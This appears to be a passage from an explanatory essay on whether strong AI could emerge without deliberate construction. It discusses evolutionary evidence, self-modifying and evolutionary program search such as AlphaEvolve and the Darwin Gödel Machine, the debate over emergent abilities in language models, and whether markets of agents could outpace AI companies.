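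Other animals provide evidence that depends less on this dispute. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from the ancestors of humans, and crows and elephants also became clever independently. Human observers would exist even if octopuses had stayed simple, so this suggests that at least some steps towards intelligence are fairly easy. But all these animals could have inherited from the worm the same feature that was very unlikely to evolve, and none of them developed human-level abilities. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution gives some reason to think human-level AI is feasible but does not rule out that intelligence is exceptionally hard to evolve.

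#### Programs that evolve

Digital evolution can begin with very little human planning. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray placed a self-copying program of 80 instructions in a simulated computer called Tierra, where copying sometimes introduced errors. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared, which used other programs' instructions to copy themselves. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google started with short random programs that could rewrite one another, and in many runs self-copying programs appeared that nobody had written. Neither system produced anything close to general intelligence. Selection in both favoured copying, and in Tierra a program could often copy itself better by becoming smaller.

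Recent systems have made more progress by combining evolution with language models. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps promising ones to change again. It found a way to multiply certain four-by-four tables of numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also cut a Gemini model's training time by 1%, so this kind of search can slightly speed up a company's work on its next model.

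In the same month, Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own code. They kept an archive of versions so that an unpromising version could still lead to a better one. In the main experiment, the agent's score on a set of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. A single run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The agent improved its tools and working methods but not the underlying language model, which Anthropic had trained.

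The cost of such a search is roughly

number of versions × cost of creating and testing one

AlphaEvolve can work with fewer attempts because its language model suggests sensible changes. Google says it needs thousands of suggestions, where an earlier system used millions. Testing also takes little compute if a computer can check each program quickly, but not if each version is a new AI model that needs training. In 2018 Google researchers evolved designs for image-recognition networks by training about 20,000 small ones, using 450 chips for a week. Testing 1,000 designs for a language model at 10²⁴ FLOP each would take 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimated total for training Grok 4.

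A deliberate search also does not count as emergence in the sense used here, because somebody chooses what to reward, writes the tests and pays for the computers, even if nobody understands the winning design. A company could use Clune's method, and a DARPA programme manager could fund it.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers also argue about "emergent abilities" in language models, which is a different subject from AI emerging without anyone building it. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger ones have. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better than chance. If such jumps are common, a company might not know what its next model can do until after training it.

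In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, the score rises from 3% to 59% to 95%. The model's skill improves steadily, but it seems to go from failing to succeeding. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, several jumps became smooth curves.

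Later work has not settled the question. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks the models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used a smoother measure of success. Some abilities may therefore have real thresholds. A scoring method that exaggerates a jump can still be the right one in practice for tasks such as accounting, where a figure with one wrong digit is wrong.

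This dispute affects how well a company can predict its own progress. A surprising jump could bring strong AI sooner than the company planned, but the company would still have built it.

### Is emergence a rival to companies and states?

Of these possibilities, only the patchwork could plausibly produce strong AI without a team trying to build it. Even then, companies would have trained most of the models and built most of the data centres, with help from public research. The work would be finished in a different way, but it would still depend on companies and states.

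It could still finish before any one company did. Thousands of businesses have records, tools and expert knowledge that AI companies lack, and a market of agents could connect them without anyone planning the whole. Against this, an AI company can organise its own teams of agents, and can use models that it has not yet released. For the market to be ahead,

gain from combining the market's agents − delay before new models reach the market > gain from the company's own teams

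Suppose the market's wider range of skills is worth ten months of progress, but its agents use models four months older than the company's. If the company's own teams are worth seven months, the market is one month behind. The market would be ahead if the company released its models as soon as they were trained. Nobody has measured these gains for work as varied as strong AI would have to do, and the experiments with agent teams suggest they could be negative for some tasks.

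Governments could affect the result without building any models. They could set common rules for how agents identify and pay one another, or let agents work in public services, as the planners in Wuhan want to do across the whole city. They could also slow the market by making businesses check every transaction.

A patchwork would matter most if companies stopped training larger models, by choice or by law. Businesses could keep connecting the agents they already had, and nobody could recall the open models that people had downloaded. A pause would therefore delay a single strong model more than it would delay a patchwork.
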